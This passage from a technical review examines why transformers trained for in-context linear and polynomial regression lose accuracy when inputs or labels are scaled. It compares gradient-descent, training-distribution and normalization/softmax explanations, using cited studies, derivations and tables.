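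These tests are of limited use for deep networks for two reasons. First, they measure error as plain MSE, which can rise under label scaling even if relative accuracy does not fall. Second, in networks with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 after every layer, for both the transformer and gradient descent. This clipping makes the error level off, so we cannot tell from the curves whether it would otherwise grow without limit.

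Most of this evidence also comes from models with linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues report that networks with softmax and LayerNorm resemble gradient descent too, but less closely and only after small changes to the architecture.

An error similar to gradient descent's also doesn't show that a transformer runs gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes a small trained network with a test error of 0.000058, about the same as four steps of gradient descent with η = 0.5. But the network seems too small to carry out four steps, since a known construction needs a larger one for just two. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that outputs the least-squares estimate for a line, and says the experimental evidence that training produces gradient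 descent is still unclear.

### Training on one covariance or many

With inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, training can store more than a single number. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that one linear-attention layer, trained on inputs with covariance Λ, converges to

ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where Γ is close to Λ if the training prompts are long. This is still one gradient step, but with a matrix in place of the step size. The matrix, called a preconditioner, makes the step longer in directions where the training inputs varied little and shorter where they varied a lot.

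If the test inputs have a different covariance Λ′, the prediction for long prompts is approximately x_queryᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w, which is correct for every query and every w only if Λ′ = Λ. Scaling the inputs by c gives Λ′ = c²Λ, so the prediction is c² times the correct value, or nine times when the inputs are tripled. Query scaling and label scaling don't change Λ′, so neither affects the relative error.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that a single linear layer fails on new covariances even when the covariance is varied during training, because the layer can store only one matrix. In the paper's experiments, larger nonlinear transformers did better, especially after training on varied covariances.

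A small calculation illustrates why depth helps. Let half the training prompts have inputs at scale 1 and half at scale 3, with so many examples that sampling noise disappears. A single step must compromise. The step size with the lowest squared error is about 0.11, which gives an NMSE of 0.0001 at scale 3 but 0.79 at scale 1, since the larger targets dominate the average. Two steps with step sizes of 1 and 1/9 leave a fraction

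(1 − c²)(1 − c²/9)

of w unexplained, which is zero at both scales. But at scale 2, which training never included, the NMSE is 2.8. The second step has allowed the model to fit both training scales without making it accurate at the scale between them.

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses deep linear attention more generally. If every training prompt has the same covariance Σ, the model stores the inverse of Σ, and one layer is then enough for long prompts. The paper also derives the error on a new covariance. Inserting c²Σ into its formula gives an NMSE of (1 − c²)²ᴸ for L layers. At c = 3, the extra layers that didn't help at the training scale raise the NMSE from 64 with one layer to about 17 million with four.

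The result changes if each training prompt has its own randomly rotated covariance. No single inverse covariance fits every prompt, so the model instead learns plain gradient descent with one step size for all directions. Extra layers reduce the error even with unlimited examples. Bordelon and colleagues describe this as a general-purpose algorithm, and it does handle new directions. But rotation doesn't change the variances themselves, so the stored step size still depends on the overall scale of the training inputs.

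Accuracy on the training distribution can hide such differences. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) examines a linear transformer that refines its answer by repeatedly taking its own output as input. Training with more of these iterations moves the model towards general gradient descent and improves its accuracy on other distributions, even when its error on the training distribution is already zero.

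Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, found a related failure in a full transformer with the GPT-2 design that Garg and colleagues used. They trained it to write successive estimates of w for inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, then tested it on inputs that varied equally in all directions. Additional steps increased the error, as they do when the step size is too large, and longer prompts made the result worse. A single linear-attention layer behaved the same way. Because they kept the average squared length of the inputs constant, their result concerns direction, not overall scale. But it shows that a network with softmax and normalization can get worse with each extra step, as the theory of linear attention suggests.

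### Steps that adapt to the data

An algorithm need not be so sensitive to its step size. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study classification, where each label is +1 or −1 depending on which side of a hidden plane the input lies. The network must find the direction θ perpendicular to that plane. It does so by reducing the loss

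L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢθᵀxᵢ)

which is large when θ puts examples on the wrong side. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by the current loss, which gives the update

θ ← θ + α Σᵢ sᵢyᵢxᵢ,  sᵢ = exp(−yᵢθᵀxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−yⱼθᵀxⱼ)

The sᵢ are softmax weights, so a single softmax attention head can compute this step exactly.

Since these weights sum to 1, no step can be longer than α times the longest input. A plain gradient step has no such limit, because the exponentials can become enormous. Multiplying the inputs by c is still equivalent to multiplying the step size by c² (and the starting value of θ by c), but a large step does not make the errors compound. The softmax concentrates on the example with the worst score, so each update adds little more than that example. The length of θ doesn't affect the predicted labels, which depend only on its direction.

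Zhang and Cao trained one softmax layer to imitate a step of plain gradient descent, but it learned a step of normalized gradient descent instead. The learned step size is still a constant that depends on the scale of the training inputs. It is approximately αe^(σ²/2), where α is the step size of the imitated step and σ² is the variance of the training inputs. If this constant is wrong, though, progress may slow without the estimate diverging.

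They then applied the layer repeatedly to 500 examples drawn from normal, Laplace or uniform distributions and stretched with a random matrix. The error in the direction of θ fell as they added layers and stayed below that of plain gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar contrast for classification, where linear attention learned a plain gradient step and softmax attention learned one whose size adapts to the prompt.

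These results don't carry over directly to regression, where the length of w matters as much as its direction. A network that normalized its regression steps to a fixed length would become sensitive to label scale instead of input scale. Scaling the inputs would cause it little trouble, because the correct w doesn't change. But if the labels were tripled, the correct w would be three times as far from the starting point, and the same number of steps would fall short.

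### Two predictions

Garg and colleagues' measurements broadly fit the first view, since scaling the inputs did far more harm than scaling the weights. The sizes of the errors fit less well. With inputs at a third of their original size, plain gradient descent would take steps that are too short, but its NMSE would stay below 1, whereas the network's NMSE was 2.7 if the published errors need the conversion used above. With tripled inputs, 12 steps of gradient descent with η = 0.5 would have produced an extremely large error, but the network's NMSE was only 0.064.

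A defender of this view could reply that the network uses different step sizes, or that softmax and normalization limit the growth of its errors. Either may be true, but a version of the view that allows any step sizes and any limits predicts little, so the version worth testing is the one without these additions.

This view predicts that under input scaling, the relative error should keep growing without limit as the inputs grow. The NMSE should eventually rise in proportion to c⁴ for one step of gradient descent, and to c⁴ᵗ for t steps. Under label scaling, the relative error should stay the same for any factor, because gradient descent from zero scales its predictions by the same factor as the labels. A badly chosen step size could explain almost any failure on larger inputs, but not a failure on larger labels, such as the one Naim and colleagues found in their polynomial networks.

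## Second view: the model has fitted its training distribution and has no general algorithm

Training measures a network's error only on prompts from the training distribution, so the network may have learned to predict well on those prompts without learning a procedure that works on others. If so, larger labels as well as larger inputs can cause it to fail, because both produce prompts outside that distribution.

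### What the training loss leaves open

In Naim and colleagues' polynomial experiments, the loss is an average over functions and inputs drawn from the training distribution. When all coefficients lie between −1 and 1, a function with a slope of 3 does not count toward this average. A program that runs least squares on every prompt therefore has the same training loss as one that runs it only when the examples fit a line with coefficients between −1 and 1, and otherwise answers zero. Minimizing this loss does not favor the first program over the second. Which of them a network comes to resemble depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and the optimizer.

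The loss even rewards using the range of the coefficients, which least squares ignores. It includes predictions made before the examples determine the function, when knowing the range helps. Suppose f(x) = ax + b and the only example so far is f(0.5) = 1.2. Since neither coefficient can exceed 1, a must lie between 0.4 and 1. The best guess is the midpoint, a = 0.7, which gives b = 0.85. The minimum-norm least-squares solution, a = 0.48 and b = 0.96, has a larger expected error. But if the label is tripled to 3.6, no allowed pair of coefficients fits the example, so the midpoint method cannot produce an estimate.

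Trained networks exploit knowledge of their training distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained on a narrow set of weight vectors beat least squares on short prompts that used weight vectors from the same set. On long prompts, the network trained on the narrowest set did worse than least squares.

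### The ideal predictor and its prior

Bayesian statistics defines the best possible predictor for a given training distribution. The prior is the probability of each function before any examples are seen. Multiplying it by the probability of the examples under each function, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the posterior. The posterior mean is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, so a network that minimized the training loss perfectly would compute it for every prompt that training can produce.

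Suppose the training functions are f(x) = wx, with w drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and a prompt is generated with w = 3. Only a slope of 3 fits the examples, but that slope has prior probability zero. The posterior is then zero divided by zero, so even the ideal predictor is undefined.

If the predictor allows for a little noise in the labels, any slope between −1 and 1 could have produced the examples, though with very low probability. The slopes closest to 3 fit best, so the posterior is concentrated just below 1. Further examples with a true slope of 3 push the posterior closer to 1 and make the predictor more confident in a slope near 1.

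A normal prior behaves differently because it gives every slope some probability. Suppose the slope w has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, all example inputs equal 1 and the labels average 3. After n examples the posterior mean is 3n/(n + 1), which is 1.5 after one example, 2.7 after ten and 2.97 after a hundred. Without noise, a single example gives exactly 3. A model that fitted normal training data perfectly would therefore lose no accuracy when the labels were scaled.

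This agrees with part of the evidence. When the labels were tripled, the one-input network trained on normal draws had only about a tenth of the error of the one trained on uniform draws. But when the labels were multiplied by 10, it also lost much of its accuracy, although the ideal predictor would have made no error. The training data cover much less than the prior does. A normal draw gives a slope beyond ±10 less than once in 10²² attempts, and the network was trained on only 32 million functions.

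### Prediction from nearby training functions

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher suggest, based on experiments with more than 30 networks, that the attention layers store relations between inputs and outputs from training. In their account, the network matches the first input in a prompt to a similar stored input and returns an output close to the stored one, which is usually wrong. Once the prompt contains an example, the network selects stored relations that also reproduce that example, and interpolates if there are several. Each further example reduces the number of relations that fit. If the prompt lies outside the training range, the closest stored relation is at the edge of that range, which would explain why predictions stop growing at boundary values.

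They argue that this is not plain memorization, because their networks are too small. Storing the 32 million training functions would take 64 million coefficients, twice the number of parameters they give for their largest networks. The network also doesn't simply average the outputs of the nearest examples. At the training scale, averaging the three nearest gives a squared error of 0.03, while the larger networks have almost none. In the last layer of one network, attention was also spread fairly evenly over most of the prompt.

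Naim, Fouilhé and Asher call the mechanism a hypothesis and say they have not fully shown that networks use it. A strict version can be checked against the later polynomial results. Suppose a predictor always answers with one of the training functions, or an average of several. If a true coefficient lies between −σ and σ, the best such a predictor can do is to use the nearest value between −1 and 1. The mean squared shortfall is (σ − 1)³/(3σ) and the mean squared coefficient is σ²/3. For linear functions, this means that

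NMSE ≥ (1 − 1/σ)³

| σ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible NMSE using training functions | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| NMSE of the degree-1 transformer | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The transformer's error is below this limit at every σ, and at σ = 2 it is a sixth of the limit. So the transformer does more than choose among the functions it was trained on. It must extend them some way beyond their original range, although this gives it little advantage by σ = 10.

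The table doesn't refute the original hypothesis, which allows a margin beyond the training range, and a wider one for larger networks. But if the margin can take any value, we can't use the hypothesis to predict much about how fast the error should rise.

### Failures without larger numbers

If unfamiliarity is the problem, networks should also fail on unfamiliar prompts whose numbers are no larger than those in training. Naim and colleagues saw this failure when they trained a network on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0.

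The test with f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5 does not show whether the network can handle coefficients between 0 and 1, which training never included. Both a and b came from the ranges −1 to 0 and 1 to 2. The test function's coefficients are within those ranges, and only its inputs are outside the range used in training. Testing f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 on inputs between 0 and 1 would show whether the network can handle the missing coefficients.

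The failure on negative inputs doesn't rule out every form of gradient descent. Plain gradient descent with one step size would do equally well on inputs between 0 and 1 and inputs between −1 and 0, averaged over positive and negative slopes, because reflecting the inputs only reverses the sign of the slope. But a gradient step that uses a stored matrix, like the one that linear attention learns, depends on where the inputs lie. If we treat the intercept as the weight on a constant input of 1, the matrix that is correct for inputs between 0 and 1 turns f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5 into −7.5x + 4.5 when the inputs lie between −1 and 0. At x = −0.5, the prediction is then 8.25 instead of 0.75.

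Networks can also do badly on numbers that are too small. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher trained one network on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Its errors were large on small numbers and fell as the test numbers grew. This fits the second view, but the squared-error loss may also be responsible, because it gives little weight to small targets when most targets are large.

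The network of Garg and colleagues lost much less accuracy when the weights were tripled than when the inputs were. By a standard bound, a weight or input vector at least three times as long as a typical one has a probability below 10⁻²⁵ under the training distribution. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the type of change as well as its distance from the training data.

### Training on half of the input space

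In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) changed the direction of the inputs instead of their size. They used 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, as Garg and colleagues did, but confined all training inputs to a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the network on inputs from this subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace at right angles to it, and from the full space. Inputs from the two subspaces have the same typical length, about 3.2, so comparing them holds magnitude fixed.

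The network did well in the training subspace and badly outside it. When the researchers mixed components from inside and outside the subspace, the error rose gradually with the share from outside. A program that ran least squares on the inside components and ignored the rest gave different errors, so the network wasn't simply doing that.

Part of this failure may come from the input embedding. Each training step changes the embedding matrix W only along directions that occur in the prompt entries. In this experiment, at least nine of the ten unfamiliar directions never occur in the training prompts, so W keeps its random starting values along them. The later layers could contain a sound regression procedure and still fail, because they never learned to process inputs embedded this way.

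Hill and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. The inputs filled all 20 dimensions, so W was trained in every direction, but the true weight vectors were confined to a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were very similar. However, the ideal Bayesian predictor would also fail in this experiment, because its prior rules out the test functions.

Hill and colleagues also found that even on familiar prompts, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were enough examples to determine w. They take this as evidence that the transformer does not emulate least squares. The gap rules out an exact solution, but almost any approximate method would also have a much larger error than least squares, which makes only rounding errors on noise-free data. In the same test, ridge regression's error was also several orders of magnitude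 higher.

A network trained on noisy labels was about as accurate on clean prompts as ridge regression, and less accurate than a network trained on clean labels. Training on noise seems to have taught it to shrink its estimates, as the ideal predictor for noisy data would. But a defender of the first view could say that the network runs a real algorithm, ridge regression, with a constant tuned to the training data.

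### A signature of familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues also looked inside the network for signs that a prompt was familiar. For each prompt, they collected the hidden vectors at all input positions, just before the network converts them into predictions. They then used singular value decomposition to find and rank the main directions in which these vectors extend. For familiar prompts, two directions dominated and were nearly the same from one prompt to the next. For unfamiliar prompts, more directions were important, and they varied between prompts.

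To measure this, the researchers pooled 20 prompts to get reference directions, then calculated how closely each prompt's first two directions matched them. They fitted a normal distribution to the pairs of numbers from familiar prompts and marked the region expected to contain 95 percent of those pairs.

| Network | Prompts from the 10-dimensional subspace inside the region | Prompts from the other 10 dimensions inside the region |
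|---|---|---|
| Trained on the subspace | 94% | 19% |
| Trained on all 20 dimensions | 91% | 93% |

The second row is a control. A network trained on both kinds of prompts processes them similarly, so the difference in the first row comes from training and not from the prompts themselves.

The signature is also connected to the predictions. The network produces each prediction by comparing the hidden vector with a fixed readout vector. For familiar prompts, the two main directions account for about 90 percent of the readout vector's squared length, and the next eight for less than 1 percent. For unfamiliar prompts, the shares are 35 and 39 percent. Directions that hardly affect the prediction on familiar prompts therefore have a large influence on it for unfamiliar prompts.

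Hill and colleagues report that prompts with a stronger signature have lower error, but they pooled familiar and unfamiliar prompts for this comparison. Any measure that separates the two groups would correlate with error, even if it were unrelated to error within each group.

The signature also can't show which view is right, because gradient descent with an unsuitable step size would produce unusual hidden vectors too. It may still be useful as a warning that a prompt is unfamiliar, though it misses about one unfamiliar prompt in five. Repeating the measurement on prompts with tripled inputs would show whether the signature also detects a change of scale.

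### Functions that training never included

The strongest evidence against the second view comes from networks that succeed on functions outside their training distribution. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analyse this for a single layer of linear attention. They first draw all training weight vectors from one r-dimensional subspace and test on another subspace at an angle θ to it. The best layer for this training data performs one gradient step and projects the result onto the training subspace, which removes any part of w that lies outside. With very long prompts and no noise, the squared error is

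r sin²θ

The mean squared target is r, so the NMSE is sin²θ, which is 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. A six-layer network with the GPT-2 architecture had the same error when given enough examples.

This result shows that the first two views can both be true of one model. The layer runs a gradient step, but the matrix it learned in training discards everything outside the training distribution. Failure on unfamiliar functions therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an algorithm.

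Kwon and colleagues then draw each training vector from one of two subspaces at right angles, never from a mixture of the two. The stored matrix now keeps both subspaces. As the prompts grow longer, the error approaches zero on every mixture, although mixtures have probability zero in training. For r = 5, their bound guarantees an NMSE below 5 percent with about 210 noise-free examples. The GPT-2 architecture again behaved similarly. In another experiment, a network trained on multiples of a single cosine failed on mixtures of three cosines, while a network trained on all three separately handled the mixtures well.

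The ideal predictor for this training data would do worse on the mixtures than the linear layer does, because it would treat every prompt as coming from one of the two subspaces. The linear layer can store only one matrix, so it can't adapt its projection to the subspace that produced the prompt, and this limit makes it generalize better to the mixtures.

Goddard and colleagues found something similar in full transformers. They drew 10-dimensional weight vectors from a spherical cap, meaning all unit vectors within an angle φ of a fixed axis. They trained 12 networks, with φ from 15 to 180 degrees, and tested each one on narrow bands across the whole sphere. Networks trained with φ below about 120 degrees were accurate only within their training cap, while those trained with a larger φ were accurate everywhere on the sphere, including the side opposite the cap.

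Noise in the labels moved the transition to about 135 degrees. Neither the number of layers nor the dimension of the problem affected it. With too few distinct training functions, even a wide cap didn't produce general accuracy.

Near-complete coverage of the sphere can't fully explain the transition. In 10 dimensions, only about 6 percent of the sphere's surface lies outside a 120-degree cap, but in 3 dimensions a quarter of it does, and the transition still occurred at roughly the same angle.

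Goddard and colleagues also compared their networks with the ideal predictor for each cap, which averages vectors from within the cap and so can't reach a target on the opposite side. Networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did better than the ideal predictor on that side, including those with caps well below the transition. As with the polynomial networks, this rules out the idea that a transformer is just a close copy of the ideal predictor.

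The two studies don't fully agree on what counts as enough diversity. Kwon and colleagues suggest that models generalize to functions within the span of the training functions, meaning all sums of their multiples. But even a 15-degree cap spans the whole space, and Goddard and colleagues' networks needed about 120 degrees to generalize. The span condition is sufficient for one linear layer with long prompts, but evidently not for a transformer. It does help explain the failure reported by Hill and colleagues, whose test vectors lay entirely outside the span. Goddard and colleagues likewise attribute that failure to the test vectors being at right angles to all the training vectors.

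### Whether diversity also covers magnitude

Most of these tests change the direction of the weight vector and keep its typical length fixed. In one experiment, however, Goddard and colleagues trained networks on vectors of length 1 and tested them on vectors of other lengths from the same cap. When the cap was at least about 45 degrees, the networks generalized to shorter vectors. Goddard and colleagues do not claim this for longer vectors, which correspond to enlarged labels.

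The prediction of Kwon and colleagues' single linear layer is proportional to the labels, so the layer still works when the labels are larger, however narrow its training distribution is. Their transformer experiments vary the angle and provide no evidence about larger labels.

There is less evidence about the diversity of inputs than about the diversity of functions. Goddard and colleagues report a noisy transition when they vary the inputs. This makes it plausible that more varied inputs would help, but it doesn't show that a network trained on many directions at one scale would be accurate at another. A single linear layer would not be, because its stored matrix is fitted to inputs of a particular size, even if the training inputs cover every direction.

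The second view therefore helps predict where a network may fail, but not what it will output there. If the training loss alone determined a network's predictions, there would be no reason to expect networks with different random starting weights to agree on unfamiliar prompts. Goddard and colleagues did get consistent average errors when they repeated training with new starting weights and new training functions, but networks can have the same average error while giving different answers. A stricter test would be to train several polynomial networks from different starting weights and compare their predictions on the same prompts with tripled labels. Widely different answers would support the second view, while close agreement would suggest that the architecture or the optimizer determines the predictions outside the training range.

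## Third view: normalization and softmax attention limit what the network can output and read

Normalization and softmax attention could make a transformer fail on larger numbers even if it has learned a sound regression method. Normalization can stop predictions from growing beyond a fixed limit, and softmax can put nearly all the attention on one or two positions in the prompt.

### Boundary values

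Naim, Fouilhé and Asher plotted the predictions of their one-input networks for single functions. In each case, the predictions followed the line up to some point and then flattened. One network had trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, so the largest possible training output was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. For f(x) = 9x, its predictions were fairly accurate while the true output lay between −30 and 30, but stayed near 30 or −30 beyond that range.

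Predictions also flattened in networks trained on values drawn from a normal distribution, even though that distribution has no largest value. For f(x) = 10x, the limits were about ±13.7 for a 12-layer network and ±12 for a six-layer one. For functions much steeper than any in training, such as 40x + 40, predictions became either constant or erratic.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher conjecture that a network memorizes the largest and smallest outputs from training and uses them as limits. We can test this against the later polynomial results. For degree 1, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, the largest training output is 2. Suppose a program always finds the right answer but replaces anything above 2 with 2 and anything below −2 with −2. Its MSE under label scaling follows from the distribution of the outputs:

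| σ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE of the right answer cut off at ±2 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| MSE of the degree-1 transformer | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 27.1 |

The match is close, and the calculation has no adjustable constants. It also shows how an abrupt limit on each prediction can produce the gradual rise in average error described earlier. But the match doesn't identify the cause, because anything that keeps predictions within the training range, including the stored relations of the second view, would give a similar curve.

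The conjecture fits less well when the query is far outside the training range. Naim and colleagues replaced the linear embedding and readout with small nonlinear networks and estimated the limits that predictions approach as the query grows. For degree 1, the limits were −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. Both are well inside the range of training outputs, and for f(x) = x both have the wrong sign. For degrees 2 to 6, the limits were between −2.4 and 2.0, also within the range that training could produce. Predictions may therefore flatten near the training extremes at first, then settle at different values as the query grows further.

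### How final normalization bounds the output

Naim and colleagues prove that a transformer must have bounded predictions if a continuous readout follows its final normalization. Let z be the last hidden vector, with d entries. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which leaves entries whose squares sum to dσ². It then divides by √(σ² + ε), so the sum of squares becomes

dσ² / (σ² + ε) ≤ d

The vector's length is now at most √d, however long z was. Multiplying by γ stretches it by a factor of at most max|γ|, and adding β lengthens it by at most ‖β‖, the length of β. Therefore

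‖LN(z)‖ ≤ max|γ|·√d + ‖β‖

The right side contains only the network's width and weights. For a width of 256, √d is 16. The vectors that satisfy this inequality form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set cannot exceed some finite value B. For a linear readout ŷ = r·LN(z) + s, we can take

B = ‖r‖(max|γ|·√d + ‖β‖) + |s|

The same proof works for RMSNorm, without the β term. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states more precisely that the output of LayerNorm lies on an ellipsoid.

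A non-constant polynomial is unbounded, because along some straight line it reduces to a non-constant polynomial in one variable. So for any given tolerance, there is an input where the polynomial exceeds B in magnitude by more than that tolerance. A transformer with final normalization therefore cannot match any non-constant polynomial everywhere, and cannot achieve distribution-independent in-context learning over an unbounded domain.

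The theorem doesn't specify the size of B, which could be 2 or 2 million depending on the weights, so it can't by itself explain why errors rise as early as σ = 2.

A small example shows how flattening could begin early. Suppose the last hidden vector is (s, 1), where s carries the answer and the other entry is fixed. Ignoring ε and γ, RMSNorm turns s into

√2·s / √(s² + 1)

Doubling s from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles this value, from 0.14 to 0.28, but doubling s from 10 to 20 raises it by less than 1 percent, from 1.407 to 1.412. Earlier layers can learn to correct for the curve over the training range, but training does not reward correction outside that range, and no correction can raise the value above √2.

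### Normalization inside the blocks

The LayerNorms before the attention and feed-forward steps don't bound the output when the query grows. As Naim and colleagues explain, each step takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input but adds its result to the unnormalized stream. For a one-number query x, the term Wx from the embedding therefore reaches the last layer at full size.

Label scaling is different because the labels are not part of the query's embedding. They affect the prediction only through attention, which receives them after normalization. Each attention output combines vectors of limited length, and the feed-forward outputs are also limited because their inputs are normalized. So for a fixed query, the vector each layer adds to the residual stream has a maximum length, however large the labels are. A GPT-2 network's predictions would therefore stay bounded under label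 scaling even without the final normalization, so removing only that normalization does not fully test the third view.

Normalization also makes large labels harder to tell apart. If s in the two-entry example is a label, labels of 10 and 20 look almost the same after normalization. Later layers would have to recover their sizes from differences much smaller than those that separated labels in training.

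Normalization can also help with regression. The least-squares slope of a line requires division by the variance of the inputs, and LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* builds a transformer that uses LayerNorm for this division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* looked for the same mechanism in ten training runs and found measurements consistent with it in two. A network that uses this mechanism would adjust to the scale of its inputs, which gradient descent with a fixed step size can't do. However, the first paper notes that queries from outside the training distribution still need study.

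### Attention concentration

Attention poses a separate problem, because softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. Without normalization, multiplying the query by c multiplies the scores and their differences by c, while multiplying the input by c multiplies both by c².

Let Δ be the gap between the largest score and the second largest, and let n be the number of positions. The weight of any other position, divided by the largest weight, is the exponential of their score difference. Hence

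aⱼ ≤ e^(−Δ)·a_top,  a_top ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

The second inequality follows from the first because the weights sum to 1. Naim and colleagues use this bound to explain how a head can lose access to most of its prompt. They measure the result with the effective context size, 1/Σaⱼ², which is n if all weights are equal and 1 if a single position has all the weight. For 40 positions where all but the top one have the same score, the numbers are:

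| Gap Δ | Largest weight | Each other weight | All other weights together | Effective context size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.935 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 1.004 |

The head averages over almost the whole prompt when the gap is 1, but when the gap is 5, one position has four times the weight of the other 39 combined.

To see whether this happens in practice, Naim and colleagues kept the examples in the training range and drew the query from the range −σ to σ. In the first layer of the degree-1 network, the average gap grew sharply from its value at σ = 1. By σ = 9, the average effective context size had fallen to about 1.8. A head that puts two thirds of its weight on one position and one third on another has an effective context size of 1.8.

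The measurement supports the mechanism but only partly explains the failure, because it covers query scaling, and the steep rise in error described earlier occurred under label scaling. In the GPT-2 design, normalization before attention also limits the lengths of the query and key vectors, so the gap can't grow without bound.

A small effective context isn't always harmful either. The gradient-descent networks of von Oswald and colleagues appeared to use their first layer to copy each input next to its label, which requires attention to only one position. The measure also doesn't show which positions a head attends to. The query may attend mainly to itself and lose the examples, or it may attend to two well-chosen examples, which are enough to determine a line.

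### Softmax attention that imitates gradient descent

Softmax attention can work as gradient descent at one scale and flatten at another. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single softmax layer, without normalization, on linear functions with 5-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. With two or more heads, it learned to predict

ŷ = m(A₊ − A₋)

Here A₊ is an average of the labels, weighted by the softmax of the scores g·(xᵢ·x_query), and A₋ is the same average with the signs of the scores reversed. The constants g and m are learned. When the scores are small, e^z is close to 1 + z, and the formula reduces to one step of gradient descent on mean-centered inputs, with step size 2gm. In the trained two-head layer, g was 0.127 and m was 3.5, so the step size was 0.89.

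At the training scale, a typical dot product between two inputs is about 2.2, so a typical score z is 0.28 and the approximation e^z ≈ 1 + z is good. Tripling the inputs raises that score to about 2.5, where e^z is about 12.8 but 1 + z is about 3.6, so the layer no longer carries out a gradient step.

The prediction also has a limit. A₊ and A₋ are averages of labels, so neither can lie outside the range of the labels in the prompt. To see the effect, take the earlier example f(x) = 2x with examples at −1, 1 and 2. Let g = 0.1, and choose m = 3.21 so that small queries get the right answer:

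| Query | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 2 | 6 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Prediction | 2.0 | 5.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 |

As the query becomes very large, A₊ approaches 4, the label of the largest example, and A₋ approaches −2, the label of the smallest. The prediction therefore approaches 3.21 × 6, or about 19.3. Softmax alone can produce a boundary value, but that value depends on the examples.

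This may explain why tripling the inputs hurt the network of Garg and colleagues much less than it would have hurt 12 steps of plain gradient descent. But it can't explain their result for small inputs, since shrinking the inputs makes the scores smaller and the approximation better. It can't explain the effect of label scaling either, because the scores in this layer depend only on the inputs, so doubling all labels exactly doubles the prediction. If softmax contributes to the failure on larger labels, the labels must affect the scores, as they can in a deeper network.

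A layer with a single softmax head learns something closer to Nadaraya–Watson regression. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, prove that training sets the width of the layer's attention window, the region around the query where examples get substantial weight. Steeper training functions make the window narrower, and noisier labels make it wider.

Collins and colleagues then tested heads on cosine functions with a maximum steepness of 1. A head trained on linear functions of similar steepness did well, but heads trained on cosines ten times steeper or ten times flatter did badly. The window's width is therefore another constant tied to the scale of training. If all inputs triple, the examples are three times as far apart, and a window of the same width covers fewer of them.

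*SSA* (2025) likewise describes softmax as "one contributor" to failures of generalization in in-context learning.

### What remains as the query keeps growing

For f(x) = wx + b, the correct prediction grows by w for each unit of x, and only the examples reveal w. Naim and colleagues prove that one softmax attention layer can't reproduce this behaviour for very large queries. They show that its output at the query's position is

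x·a + b± + (a remainder that shrinks to zero)

as x goes to plus or minus infinity. The vector a depends on the weights and the length of the prompt, but not on the values of the examples. These affect only b±, which doesn't grow with x and can differ between positive and negative queries.

The proof follows from the scores. An example entry t has the score αxt, where α is a constant fixed by the head's weights, while the query's own position has the score αx². This leaves three possibilities:

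- If α is positive, the query's own score eventually exceeds all others, and the head attends only to the query. Its output is then x times a fixed vector.
- If α is negative, the head ignores the query and attends to the smallest entry in the prompt when x is large and positive, or the largest when x is large and negative. Its output doesn't grow with x.
- If α is zero, all positions have equal weight, and the contribution of x depends only on the number of positions.

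The lemma makes strong simplifying assumptions. All entries are single numbers with the same linear embedding, and there are no position vectors, bias terms or normalization. The query attends to itself as well as to the examples. The lemma covers one attention layer without feed-forward steps, and only in the limit of very large queries, so it doesn't show what happens when the query is three times larger than in training.

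A similar conclusion holds for a full GPT-2 network with a linear embedding W and a linear readout r. Normalization limits the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream, so for a large query x the last hidden vector is Wx plus a remainder of bounded length. Without final normalization, the prediction would therefore be (r·W)x plus a bounded remainder, and its slope for large queries, r·W, would be the same for every function in the prompt.

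With final normalization, the size of x disappears, and for large positive or negative queries the normalized vector approaches

β ± γ ⊙ (W − μ_W) / σ_W

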